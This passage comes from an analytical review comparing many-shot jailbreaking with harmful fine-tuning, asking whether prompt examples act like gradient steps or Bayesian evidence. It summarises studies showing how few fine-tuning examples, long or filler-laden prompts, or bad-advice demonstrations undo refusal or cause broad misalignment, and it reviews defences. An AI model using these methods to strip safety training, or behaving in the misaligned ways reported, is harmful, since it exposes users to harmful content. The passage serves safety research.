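The trained and untrained networks both average about 0.09 on attention outputs, which supports the claim that training adds nothing. On attention maps, the trained network averages 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, so the paper's conclusion that untrained models score higher is too broad. The comparison also leaves out AGNews, where the trained model had its highest scores on both measures, 0.18 and 0.50. The finding removes most of the support that attention outputs gave to the fine-tuning view, but some of the similarity in attention maps may be real.

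Deutch and colleagues also object that information flows differently in gradient descent and in-context learning. Ordinary fine-tuning computes the error at the end of the network and works backwards, so the change to an early layer depends on every later layer. A model reading a prompt works forwards, so an early layer cannot use what later layers will compute. The team built a version of gradient descent that avoids this mismatch by turning each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next word and training the layer only on that prediction's error. This version matched the effects of the prompt more closely than ordinary fine-tuning did, with similarity rising from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention maps.

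These scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that the new method scored better only because it made larger updates. Their measures also assume that every layer performs gradient descent on itself, so they could miss a looser correspondence. But if learning from prompts resembled a forward-only variant of gradient descent, that would link many-shot jailbreaking to a kind of training that attackers don't use, because harmful fine-tuning uses the ordinary backward pass.

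### An optimiser that is not gradient descent

The best evidence that transformers optimise anything in context comes from small networks trained on regression. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that even these networks work more like a second-order method, which is faster than gradient descent because it uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope to calculate how far to move.

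The earlier examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), show the difference. The sum of the squared inputs is 5 and the sum of the products is 10, so the best weight is 10/5 = 2. Iterative Newton, the method Fu and colleagues use for comparison, approximates 1/5 by repeatedly replacing a guess m with 2m − 5m². Starting from 0.1, the guesses are 0.1, 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992, which give weights of 1, 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 reaches the same weights after one, two, four and eight steps, so each Newton iteration doubles the number of gradient steps needed to match it.

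Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 inputs and up to 40 examples, then read out a prediction from each layer. Between the third and ninth layers, each layer improved the prediction about as much as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the layers grew exponentially, and some single layers improved the prediction as much as hundreds of steps. When the inputs varied far more in some directions than in others, which greatly slows gradient descent, the transformer still performed as well as 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps.

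The networks had the same limits as those of von Oswald and colleagues, since they learned only regression, mostly without noise. The two algorithms are also hard to tell apart by their predictions alone. The transformer's errors had a similarity of 0.991 with Newton's and 0.957 with gradient descent's, and the case for Newton's method rests mainly on speed. Fu and colleagues note later work showing that a variant of gradient descent can reach the same speed by approximating the inverse indirectly, so a supporter of the gradient view can still call the process gradient descent by broadening the term to include such variants.

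Widening the definition of gradient descent to include methods like Newton's creates a problem for the account of jailbreaks, which treats N demonstrations in a prompt as N ordinary training steps. If real models did something like Newton's method, a few demonstrations could have the effect of many steps, and the number of shots would be a poor guide to the equivalent amount of fine-tuning.

### Tests on newer models

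Most of this evidence comes from models that are several generations old. Deutch and colleagues used a GPT model with 1.3 billion weights, and the context window of LLaMA-7B was too short for the 512 examples that fine-tuning needed. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B on six text classification datasets, with up to 30 demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the question. They gave the same demonstrations to two simple classifiers. Logistic regression stands for learning by gradient descent, while k-nearest neighbours has no training step and gives each question the most common label among the most similar examples.

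When the demonstrations were relevant, the language models agreed with both classifiers, and slightly more with nearest neighbours. On news topics, with ten examples, all five methods scored 88% or 89%. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, the language models scored between 90% and 93%, while the classifiers scored 72% or 73%. This is probably because the language models could also use what they had learned in training.

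This is modest evidence against gradient descent. Narnoli and Surdeanu trained a small classifier on summaries of the text instead of fine-tuning the language models, and they warn that a more complex gradient-trained classifier might give a different result. Nearest neighbours is also close to the kernel gradient descent that Dragutinović and colleagues found in softmax attention, where examples similar to the question have the most influence, so a model could resemble both.

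Other results are mixed. *Learning without training* mentions a 2022 finding that replacing the labels in a prompt with random ones did not dramatically reduce performance, which is odd if the model is training on those labels. But Narnoli and Surdeanu describe 2025 work by Zhou and colleagues in which unusual examples influenced language models more than expected ones did. Gradient descent has this property because a surprising example produces a larger error, though Bayesian updating can have it too. *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a May 2026 review, observes that experiments on in-context learning often contradict each other because they are sensitive to their settings.

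### Long prompts without harmful content

None of those studies involved refusal. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether a many-shot jailbreak depends on what the shots contain or only on how long the prompt is. They tested models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families on 50 clearly harmful requests, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and GPT-4o as the judge.

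The prompt's length mattered more than its content. At a given length, the number of harmful exchanges and the kind of harm made little difference. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Repeating a single exchange also worked better on Llama than a varied set of harmful exchanges. Meaningless filler text matched or beat the harmful exchanges on Llama models, most clearly on Llama 3.1.

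If these results hold generally, gradient steps on harmful answers can't be the main reason long prompts defeat safety training, because most of these prompts contained no harmful answers. The Bayesian view's odds formula has the same problem. A well-behaved assistant and a badly behaved one are about equally likely to give a polite answer to a harmless question, so such an answer should barely change the odds.

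The most important complication is that every comparison of content included a malicious instruction as well as the shots. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted harmful shots until the prompt approached its maximum length. Long filler may therefore weaken a model's resistance to the instruction rather than teach it to comply. With the malicious instruction, success rates typically rose early, fell, and rose again near the limit, whereas Anil and colleagues found a smooth improvement. The two curves aren't directly comparable, though, because Kim and colleagues counted successful attacks, while Anil and colleagues fitted their power law to the probability of particular answers.

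Llama 3.1 is also a poor model for testing whether harmful content matters. Kim and colleagues note that Meta reported improving its defences against many-shot jailbreaking through supervised training, which may have weakened the effect of harmful shots but not of harmless ones. In the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had not had this training, they found the opposite pattern, in which harmful shots made harmful answers more likely and harmless shots did not. Content can therefore matter a great deal, but a pretrained model has no safety training to undo, so this result is little evidence of how a prompt undoes it.

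The fine-tuning view can better explain the effect of harmless shots than that of meaningless text. Harmless training data also weakened refusal in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so the analogy predicts that harmless shots should have some effect. But in those experiments the attack success rate was about three times as high after harmful training data as after harmless data, whereas in Kim and colleagues' prompts, harmful shots were less effective than harmless ones on Llama. Extending the analogy to meaningless text would require showing that fine-tuning on the same text also weakens refusal.

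The token patch does not help here, because the identity holds for any prompt and would have fit the opposite of Kim and colleagues' finding equally well.

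## Do examples in the prompt and examples in training undo refusal at the same rate?

On the fine-tuning view, N harmful demonstrations in a prompt should weaken refusal about as much as training on the same N examples. But in published results, fine-tuning has removed most of a model's refusals with ten examples, while many-shot prompts usually need dozens or hundreds. This difference alone doesn't refute the view, because the size of a gradient step is adjustable. Safety training allows a second comparison, because it forces many-shot attackers to write longer prompts and the rival accounts imply different increases in length.

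### Ten examples and five gradient steps

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, going through the data five times. One was Llama-2-7b-Chat. The other was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through the company's paid service. They then put 330 new harmful requests to each model and had GPT-4 rate the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the top rating, in per cent, was:

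| Model | Before training | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 91.8 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

The Llama run with ten examples used all ten in every gradient step, and five steps were enough for the model to give the most harmful kind of answer to half of the requests. The matching GPT-3.5 run cost less than $0.20. Both fine-tuned models had a standing instruction to do whatever users ask, but the original models refused almost everything with the same instruction. Going from 50 to 100 examples changed little on either model, and going from 10 to 50 also changed little on GPT-3.5.

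Many-shot prompts undid refusal much more slowly per example than fine-tuning did on models of the same period. In Anil and colleagues' tests, Claude 2.0 refused nearly everything after eight demonstrations and still refused more than a quarter of requests in every harmful category after 205.

The comparison also depends on repetition, because training usually shows the model each example several times, while a many-shot prompt normally shows it once. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten training conversations with no harmful content, in which the model took on the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant. GPT-3.5 gave the most harmful kind of answer to 7.3% of requests after three passes over these conversations, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Llama reached 54.2% after three passes and then levelled off at around 70%.

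Fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened refusal less. One pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% on GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% on Llama. After training on Dolly, a similar collection, the rates were 23.9% and 12.1%. In further runs on Alpaca, larger training steps and smaller batches generally raised the rate more, but extra passes did not always do so. Qi and colleagues suggest that overfitting also makes a model worse at answering harmful requests.

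These results come from models that OpenAI and Meta have long since replaced, but Zhang and colleagues' work on newer models suggests that the weakness remained. Besides their results with 100 harmful examples, they found that training GPT-4.1 (released in April 2025) on harmless database queries raised its attack success rate from 0% to 12.4%.

### How much data counts as one shot

In some later experiments, undoing refusal took far more data than Qi and colleagues needed. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) tests plain fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, increasing the total while keeping the proportion fixed. The model gave harmful answers to 16.2% of test requests after 1,000 examples, 38.7% after 1,500, 55.7% after 2,000 and 63.2% after 2,500. The rate rose by less with each additional 500 examples, first by 22.5 percentage points, then by 17 and 7.5.

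The curve looks rather like the many-shot curve for deception requests on Claude 2.0, which rose from 18.4% at 32 shots to 51.2% at 128. That rise took four times as many shots, while a similar rise from fine-tuning took only twice as much data. Comparing ratios avoids having to decide how many training examples equal one shot, but the models, requests and judges all differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

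Mixing in harmless data doesn't explain why this experiment needed so many examples. When Zhang and colleagues added 100 harmful examples to a dataset of database queries, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% after training on the harmful examples alone. The number of harmful examples, the number of passes over the data and the size of each training step all affect the outcome. Researchers often vary the number of passes and keep the data fixed. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), for example, tracks attack success over multiple passes on three models of seven or eight billion weights, and one of its datasets has just 100 harmful pairs.

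This leaves the fine-tuning view without a clear way to convert training into shots. The smallest run on Llama used ten examples and five gradient steps, and processed fifty examples counting repeats, so it could correspond to five, ten or fifty shots. The implicit learning rate, the size of the step that one demonstration supposedly causes, is also unknown. If researchers can choose the unit and the learning rate freely, they can make the view match the attack success rate at any one prompt length. The view makes a prediction only if they set both at one length and then use them to predict the success rate at other lengths.

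### The missing comparison

A direct test would take one safety-trained model and a fixed list of harmful examples. It would put the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 examples in the prompt, and train a separate copy of the model on each of those sets, in the same order, with one step per example. Every version would then get the same new requests, and the same judge would score the responses. No published comparison of this kind has turned up, though one may exist. Shen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on news topics and sentiment, but used a pretrained model with no refusals to undo.

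For refusal, the nearest thing is a pair of papers that attacked the same two models. In this table, the rates without an attack and after fine-tuning come from Zhang and colleagues, and the many-shot rates from Chen and colleagues, all in per cent:

| Model | No attack | Many-shot prompt, highest rate | After training on 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 63.5 | 95.5 |
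| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 39.5 | 98.8 |

Zhang and colleagues used the 330 requests from Qi and colleagues, with the HarmBench classifier as the judge, while Chen and colleagues used HarmBench's own requests, with LlamaGuard-3 as the judge. Given these differences, a gap of a few points would not be meaningful, but the gaps here are 32 and 59 points.

The many-shot attack also seems to stall at a lower level. Llama's apparent peak, at 64 shots, is well below what fine-tuning achieves, and rates on other models were lower still at 256 shots, with 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. A series of small training steps on the same kind of data should keep going until the model complies nearly every time. The fine-tuning view could still hold if the implicit learning rate shrinks as the prompt grows. Softmax gives attention a fixed total to share out, so each demonstration may count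 for less in a longer prompt. If so, shots don't correspond to equal-sized gradient steps.

Vulnerability to one attack also didn't predict vulnerability to the other. Before any attack, Qwen was more compliant than Llama, yet it resisted the many-shot prompt better. Fine-tuning brought both to nearly the same level of compliance. Two models are too few to establish a pattern.

The two attacks are more alike in how their effects vary with model size. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that harmful fine-tuning can have a greater effect on larger models, and Anil and colleagues found that larger models learned faster from harmful demonstrations in the prompt. But we would expect both results if larger models are better learners in general, even if they learn from prompts and from training by unrelated means.

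### Refusals among the harmful examples

Another way to compare the attacks is to mix refusals into the harmful data. Qi and colleagues added safe examples (harmful requests answered with refusals) to the 100 harmful ones and trained GPT-3.5 on both. The share of answers with the top harm rating fell from 91.8% with no safe examples to 72.1% with ten, 26.4% with fifty and 23.0% with a hundred. Even with equal numbers of safe and harmful examples, the model was much less safe than the original.

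Zhang and colleagues got better results with a single refusal, which they trained on after the harmful examples instead of alongside them. Ten passes over it were enough to restore refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat, whether the model had been trained on 10 harmful examples or 1,000, and in Llama-2 models with 13 billion and 70 billion weights. They offer a possible theoretical explanation for the speed. If its assumptions hold, the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the starting error, so a badly damaged model needs few more steps than a slightly damaged one.

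Refusals therefore seem to have more effect in training when they come last, as Chen and colleagues' refusal example did in prompts. This supports the fine-tuning view, at least the version in which later training steps can overwrite earlier ones. However, the two training experiments used different models and different refusals, and the late refusal was trained for ten passes with no harmful examples to counteract it. Training one model on the same data in both orders would show whether timing caused the difference.

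### Safety training against longer prompts

If examples of compliance in a prompt can undo safety training, more safety training should make many-shot jailbreaking harder, either by raising the power law's intercept C or by lowering its exponent α.

Anil and colleagues fitted the power law at successive stages of training. C rose during both ordinary supervised training and reinforcement learning, while α did not fall. The models became less likely to misbehave with no examples, but each further demonstration helped the attacker as much as before. Reinforcement learning can also make a model's probabilities more extreme in general, which would raise C by making any unusual answer less likely, without making the model safer. Anil and colleagues ran extra experiments and concluded that this was not the main reason C rose.

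They then trained a model directly against the attack, using harmless answers to many-shot prompts of up to ten shots, and tested it on attacks of up to 30 shots. C rose again, and α hardly changed. Reinforcement learning gave the same result on a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family that had not yet undergone it. For this training, they replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot attacks, and a reward model penalised harmful answers. Raising the share of attacks to half of all training prompts made no qualitative difference.

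Unlike harmful examples, harmless examples in the prompt stopped making similar answers more likely after enough targeted supervised training, and α for harmless answers went to zero. Both main views can explain this, since an example that the model already gets right produces almost no gradient and adds almost no evidence.

Training also did not noticeably raise K, the floor below which the negative log-likelihood cannot fall. A higher floor would limit the attack's success however long the prompt became, and Anil and colleagues name a higher floor and a lower α as the two effects that would really help. Arora and colleagues report conflicting evidence. They fitted a lower ceiling on compliance for the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which amounts to a higher floor, though they measured only an opening phrase and Anil and colleagues measured whole answers.

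### Multiplying the shots or adding to them

How much protection does a higher intercept give? With K at zero, the attack reaches a target negative log-likelihood τ when C·n^(−α) = τ. Solving for the number of shots gives

n = (C/τ)^(1/α)

With τ set at 10, the formula gives these prompt lengths:

| C | Shots needed if α = 0.5 | Shots needed if α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 400 | 160,000 |
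| 400 | 1,600 | 2,560,000 |

When α falls to 0.25, each doubling of C multiplies the number of shots an attack needs by sixteen instead of four. A developer whose model learns slowly from its prompt therefore gains far more from the same increase in C. Larger models have larger exponents, so their developers gain less. Anil and colleagues found that combining the shots with another jailbreak could lower C, which shortens the prompt an attacker needs by the same kind of factor.

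The Bayesian odds formula instead implies that a given cut in the prior adds a fixed number of shots. The thousandfold cut in the earlier example added 69 shots, and it would add 69 to an attack of any length.

The simplest version of the fine-tuning view makes almost the same prediction. Suppose that compliance is a single yes-or-no choice, and let z be the log of the odds that the model complies and p the probability. The gradient of −log p with respect to z is −(1 − p), so one step on a compliant example changes z to

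z + η(1 − p)

While p is close to zero, each gradient step raises the log odds by almost exactly η, just as each piece of evidence does in the Bayesian formula. With η at 0.1, the model reaches even odds after about 148 steps if it starts from odds of one in a million, and after about 217 if it starts from one in a billion, a difference of 69 again. Gradient descent and Bayesian updating diverge only once compliance becomes likely, because each gradient step raises the log odds by less as p grows.

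So neither view, in its simplest form, predicts the power law's multiplication, and both predict the same effect from extra safety training. Each can be adjusted. For instance, later shots count for less in the model that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, so the number of extra shots needed grows with the length of the prompt.

The experiments also don't yet show whether training multiplies the curve by a constant or adds a constant to it. In Anil and colleagues' chart for ordinary supervised training on insults, which covers prompts of up to about 32 shots, the negative log-likelihood stays roughly between 100 and 120. Suppose that without this training the value falls from 105 at two shots to 100 at 32 shots, and that training raises the two-shot value to 115. The new value at 32 shots would then be 109.5 if training multiplies the curve and 110 if it adds to it. This difference is too small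 to see in such data, yet the two rules give very different forecasts for a prompt with thousands of shots. The claim that safety training leaves the slope unchanged has the same weakness, because it rests on short prompts and a narrow range of values.

### Training that flattens the slope

In 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery reached a more hopeful conclusion after training Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples in a single pass. Some examples were many-shot attacks that ended with the assistant refusing or no longer insulting the user. The rest were normal conversations and number puzzles. The attacks had 8 to 49 shots for harmful requests and 8 to 65 for insults.

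They combined this with input sanitisation, in which the company running the model strips the special role markers from the user's input. An attacker then has to invent labels for the speakers in the fake dialogue. Half of the attacks in the training set used such labels.

They measured the slope of the negative log-likelihood on logarithmic axes, using prompts of up to 48 shots. A negative slope means that further shots help the attacker, and zero means that they make no difference:

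| Attack | Sanitised, no extra training | Trained | Trained and sanitised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as training | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, second source | −0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Harmful requests, third source | −0.007 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Training raised the slope to zero or above on three of the four sets, so adding shots no longer helped the attack. On the first set, the attack still gained from added shots, but more slowly. Training also increased the share of answers that two AI judges found appropriate. With 48 shots and the original model, the judges found 54% and 56% of answers appropriate on the first set, and 3% and 4% on insults. After training, both judges found 98% appropriate on the first set, and the figures on insults were 97% and 100%.

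Anil and colleagues had worried that protecting a model against many-shot attacks would damage its in-context learning. The training caused no such damage on the one puzzle used to check this, which the model could solve only by studying examples. The trained model did as well on it as the original. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests, although the judges preferred the original model's style in ordinary conversation.

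Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference between their results and the earlier ones to the invented labels in their training data. Without those labels, they write, the trained model failed to generalise beyond its training set. They also suspect that input sanitisation worked partly because a model of this size has trouble understanding unfamiliar labels. Anil and colleagues, by contrast, had found that changing the labels made the attack stronger on Claude 2.0 without affecting the slope.

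The two studies also differ in how far they tested beyond the training range, which may matter more. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 and tested on 48. A model could learn to refuse after any prompt of a familiar length and still comply at several times that length. On the first set, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start working at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, which they describe as four times the model's context window. But Kim and colleagues ran prompts of up to 128,000 tokens on Llama 3.1 models, so a 32,000-token prompt would probably fit. Running one would be an easy test of whether the slope stays flat.

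If the slope stays flat, the claim that safety training changes only the prior is wrong. A lower prior would delay the attack but leave every demonstration as persuasive as before. The Bayesian view can still explain the result if training also changed what demonstrations are evidence of. On this explanation, the model was trained on thousands of conversations in which a misbehaving assistant ends by refusing, so a hundred bad answers no longer make another one likely. This is reasonable, but it means dropping the prediction that a long enough prompt always overcomes safety training.

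The fine-tuning view explains this less easily. It predicts that each harmful demonstration should still move the trained model a small step towards compliance, since the model still learns from other examples in its prompt. Perhaps the training stopped those steps only for harmful demonstrations. If so, harmful fine-tuning might still undo refusal as quickly as before, even in a model that now resists long prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery did not test this, but they accept that anyone with the weights of an open model can undo its safety training. Measuring how many fine-tuning examples that takes before and after their defence would show whether resistance to many-shot jailbreaking carries over to harmful fine-tuning.

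In ordinary runs, they computed the error only on the final, well-behaved reply. In one side experiment, they also computed it on some of the fake assistant's harmful answers earlier in the prompt, so the model trained on the text that makes up a many-shot attack. The slopes became much flatter, and the model's written answers still looked good in their tests. They left this method out of their final defence because the model might have been learning bad behaviour that the tests missed. Qi and colleagues found that a few training steps were enough to remove refusal when a harmful answer was the assistant's only reply. In this experiment, where the harmful answers were part of an attack that ended in a refusal, training on them was accompanied by greater resistance to the attack.

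## Do both attacks spread to requests unlike the examples?

In published experiments, putting examples in a prompt and training on them often affect different requests, which suggests that they don't always change a model in the same way. Training on a narrow set of bad examples can change how a model behaves on many unrelated subjects. Putting such examples in a prompt has this effect on some models but not others, and mainly when the prompt presents them as behaviour to continue. With facts, one controlled study found the reverse, in that a model inferred more from text in its prompt than from training on the same text.

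### Demonstrations on the wrong topic

Anil and colleagues tested whether a many-shot attack spreads across topics by using demonstrations on different topics from the final request. The final requests came from their "deception" category, which includes disinformation and fake reviews. The attack failed when all the demonstrations came from the "discrimination" category. When they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with deception demonstrations. Anil and colleagues concluded that a long enough prompt with varied enough demonstrations might work as a "universal" jailbreak.

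The results in their appendix are less clear-cut. They repeated the second test with each of the four categories as the target. For most targets, the attack was weaker when the demonstrations left out the target's own category, although success still rose steadily with the number of shots. On HarmBench, demonstrations of the same kind of harm as the request also helped, mainly in short prompts. The topic of the demonstrations therefore matters, but less as the prompt gets longer.

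The Bayesian view can explain why discrimination demonstrations alone failed. Suppose the model allows for three kinds of assistant: one that refuses all harmful requests, one that complies only with discriminatory ones, and one that complies with everything. Before the model reads the prompt, the second is ten times as probable as the third. These two are equally likely to give a discriminatory answer, so the ratio stays at ten to one however many such answers the prompt contains. The probability of complying with a deception request then levels off at 1/11, or about 9%. Demonstrations on several topics rule out the second assistant, so the probability approaches one.

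But the ten-to-one ratio is an assumption chosen to fit the result. If the ratio were reversed, the same argument would predict that discrimination demonstrations work on deception requests. So the Bayesian view is consistent with the finding but did not predict it.

The failure is harder to explain on the fine-tuning view. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal in general, so training on discriminatory answers alone should weaken it for deception too, and so should a prompt that acts like that training. The view could still hold if gradients from different kinds of harm point in different directions, as Chen and colleagues suggest, because training on one kind then need not weaken refusal of another. Checking this would require fine-tuning a model on discrimination alone and testing it on deception.

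Anil and colleagues credit the greater variety of the successful prompt, but similarity could also explain the result. Unlike the failed prompt, the successful one included violent or hateful content and regulated goods, and one of these categories may be closer to deception than discrimination is. Testing examples from each category alone on deception requests would show whether variety made the difference.

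### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In the best-known study of how the effects of fine-tuning spread, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code and found that they then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this behaviour at rates of about 20% in GPT-4o and 50% in GPT-4.1. Later researchers produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports.

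A jailbroken model answers harmful requests, while an emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to harmless ones. Emergent misalignment is still a useful test of whether examples in a prompt act like fine-tuning. If they do, a prompt of narrow examples should cause misbehaviour on as wide a range of requests as training on those examples does.

Two explanations of why training spreads misbehaviour so far should then apply to prompts as well. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that it is easier for the optimiser to make a model misbehave in general than on one subject only. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) raises the possibility of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what earlier training taught, including safe behaviour. A prompt overwrites nothing, so if forgetting is a large part of the explanation, prompts should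 spread misbehaviour less than training does.

The spread from training also has limits. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 questions that people had put to chatbots and measured how far each question's activation lay from the average activation of the training prompts, in the model before its narrow training. They then trained the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers for evil from 0 to 100. The farther a question lay from the training data, the less evil the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before the training, the correlation was only −0.07. The scores are a weak point, since their correlation with human ratings was only 0.6.

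### Bad advice in a prompt

In October 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that narrow examples in a prompt can also cause broad misalignment. They attributed this to a conflict between a model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that such prompts both expose the model to harmful text and end with an empty slot for the assistant's next answer, which encourages the model to continue in the same way.

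To separate the two, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial advice, either as the assistant's answers to users or as excerpts from documents. They then asked it 64 questions, most on other subjects, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Across ten sets of eight examples, the model gave misaligned answers to 30.6% of questions when the advice appeared as the assistant's answers and 0.6% when it appeared in documents. Reckless advice about extreme sports gave almost the same results, 32.3% and 0.8%.

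The misbehaviour spread to unrelated subjects. When asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model advised cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 35 questions with no connection to money, physical risk, health or crime, the rate of misbehaviour after the finance demonstrations was still 28.6%. Human raters who did not know which prompt had produced each answer found a similar gap.

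In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues presented one set of eight finance answers in several ways. The percentages of misaligned answers were these:

| How the prompt presented the bad advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations, with a slot for the next answer | 37.5 |
| Excerpts from documents | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0.0 |
| A log of an assistant's answers | 3.9 |
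| The same log, with an instruction to continue the pattern | 52.3 |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue the pattern | 68.0 |

Telling the model to continue the pattern produced no misaligned answers when the documents contained sensible advice of the same length. Misaligned answers required both harmful content and a cue to imitate it.

The Bayesian view fits this result well, because an assistant's past answers are evidence about how that assistant behaves, while an excerpt from a document is mostly evidence about what somebody wrote. The view can also accommodate another result from Liu and colleagues, in which a system message telling the model to treat the examples as untrusted evidence cut the rate from between 40% and 56% to zero. But it is flexible enough here to fit almost any effect of wording. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary instruction following predicts the same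 pattern, because following the examples is harmful only when they show bad behaviour.

The fine-tuning view's prediction is less clear. Its formula sums the gradients of harmful answers to particular requests, so it has no term for documents without requests or for an instruction to continue. The system message and the written warning that Anil and colleagues tested pose the same problem, because neither contains an answer to learn from.

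However, format has a similar effect in real fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that training on documents written by people did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while training on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. When Li and colleagues rewrote training data in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Prompting and training therefore both seem to spread misbehaviour best when the examples look like an assistant answering a user. This is some of the better evidence for claim (a), that the two attacks produce the same behaviour. It doesn't show that they share a mechanism, since a model that has learned what an assistant's turn looks like might treat such text differently from other text, whether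 it appears in a prompt or in training data.

### The same kinds of examples, in different models

The prompt's effect also varied widely between models. With finance demonstrations, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers to 10.9% of questions and Kimi K2.5 to 1.6%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in a smaller test of 32 answers per condition. The open Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion weights also gave none after eight finance demonstrations, and the largest gave none after 128.

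Li and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in the 14- and 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 models by training them on the same kind of narrow datasets that Liu and colleagues drew their demonstrations from. The models' resistance to examples in a prompt therefore didn't carry over to training. This is the closest thing to a comparison on a single model, and it counts against the strict version of claim (a). Fine-tuning usually uses far more than eight examples. That difference can't easily explain why 128 demonstrations had no effect on the largest Qwen2.5 model, although a training set of thousands would still be much larger.

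In models where both methods work, the rates of misaligned answers can look similar. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate from zero to 40.7%. Gemini reached 30.6% with eight demonstrations. But the models and tests differed, and the choice of questions alone can change the rate a lot. On a second set of questions, designed to bring out bad traits, Gemini's rate with finance demonstrations was between 53% and 58%.

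Going beyond eight examples weakened the effect on Gemini. Gemini's rate after finance demonstrations was about 40% with two, four or eight examples, 27.4% with 16 and 7.8% with 64, as the model refused more often. Both the gradient-step account and the Bayesian odds formula predict that the rate will rise or level off with more examples, as the success rate of many-shot jailbreaks on Claude 2.0 did. Liu and colleagues used a single set of examples for this test, so they can't tell whether the number of examples, their content or the length of the prompt caused the fall.

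Li and colleagues compared the two methods more directly, on four open models with 27 to 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned copies of each model on insecure code, and prompted the originals with eight examples of evil answers to general questions. On 2,000 chatbot questions, the fine-tuned models' answers scored an average of 27.7 for evil, and the prompted models' answers scored 17.5. As questions got further from the training data, the fine-tuned models' evil scores fell (average correlation −0.75), but the prompted models' scores rose (correlation +0.43).

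The apparent sharp difference in how the two methods spread may come from how distance was measured. Li and colleagues measured every distance from the insecure code, which the prompted models never saw. The prompts instead contained open-ended questions with evil answers, which probably lie far from requests for code. The prompted models' misbehaviour may therefore also have faded with distance from their own examples, which would look like a rise with distance from the code. Using the same examples for both methods, and measuring distance from those examples, would settle the question. If examples in a prompt act like weight updates, the two patterns should then match question by question.

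### Facts from a prompt and facts from training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset with putting the same data in its prompt, though the data were facts, not harmful answers. Fine-tuning ran for 200 to 1,000 steps, and for the largest datasets the text in the prompt was cut to an eighth. They then tested the model on conclusions that followed from the text but did not appear in it.

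One dataset described fictional celebrities in sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The test gave the description and asked the model to choose the name from four options. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model got nearly every answer right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, fewer than the 25% expected from guessing. The training text also included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model, unlike the model with the dataset in its prompt, always chose names it had seen after a description.

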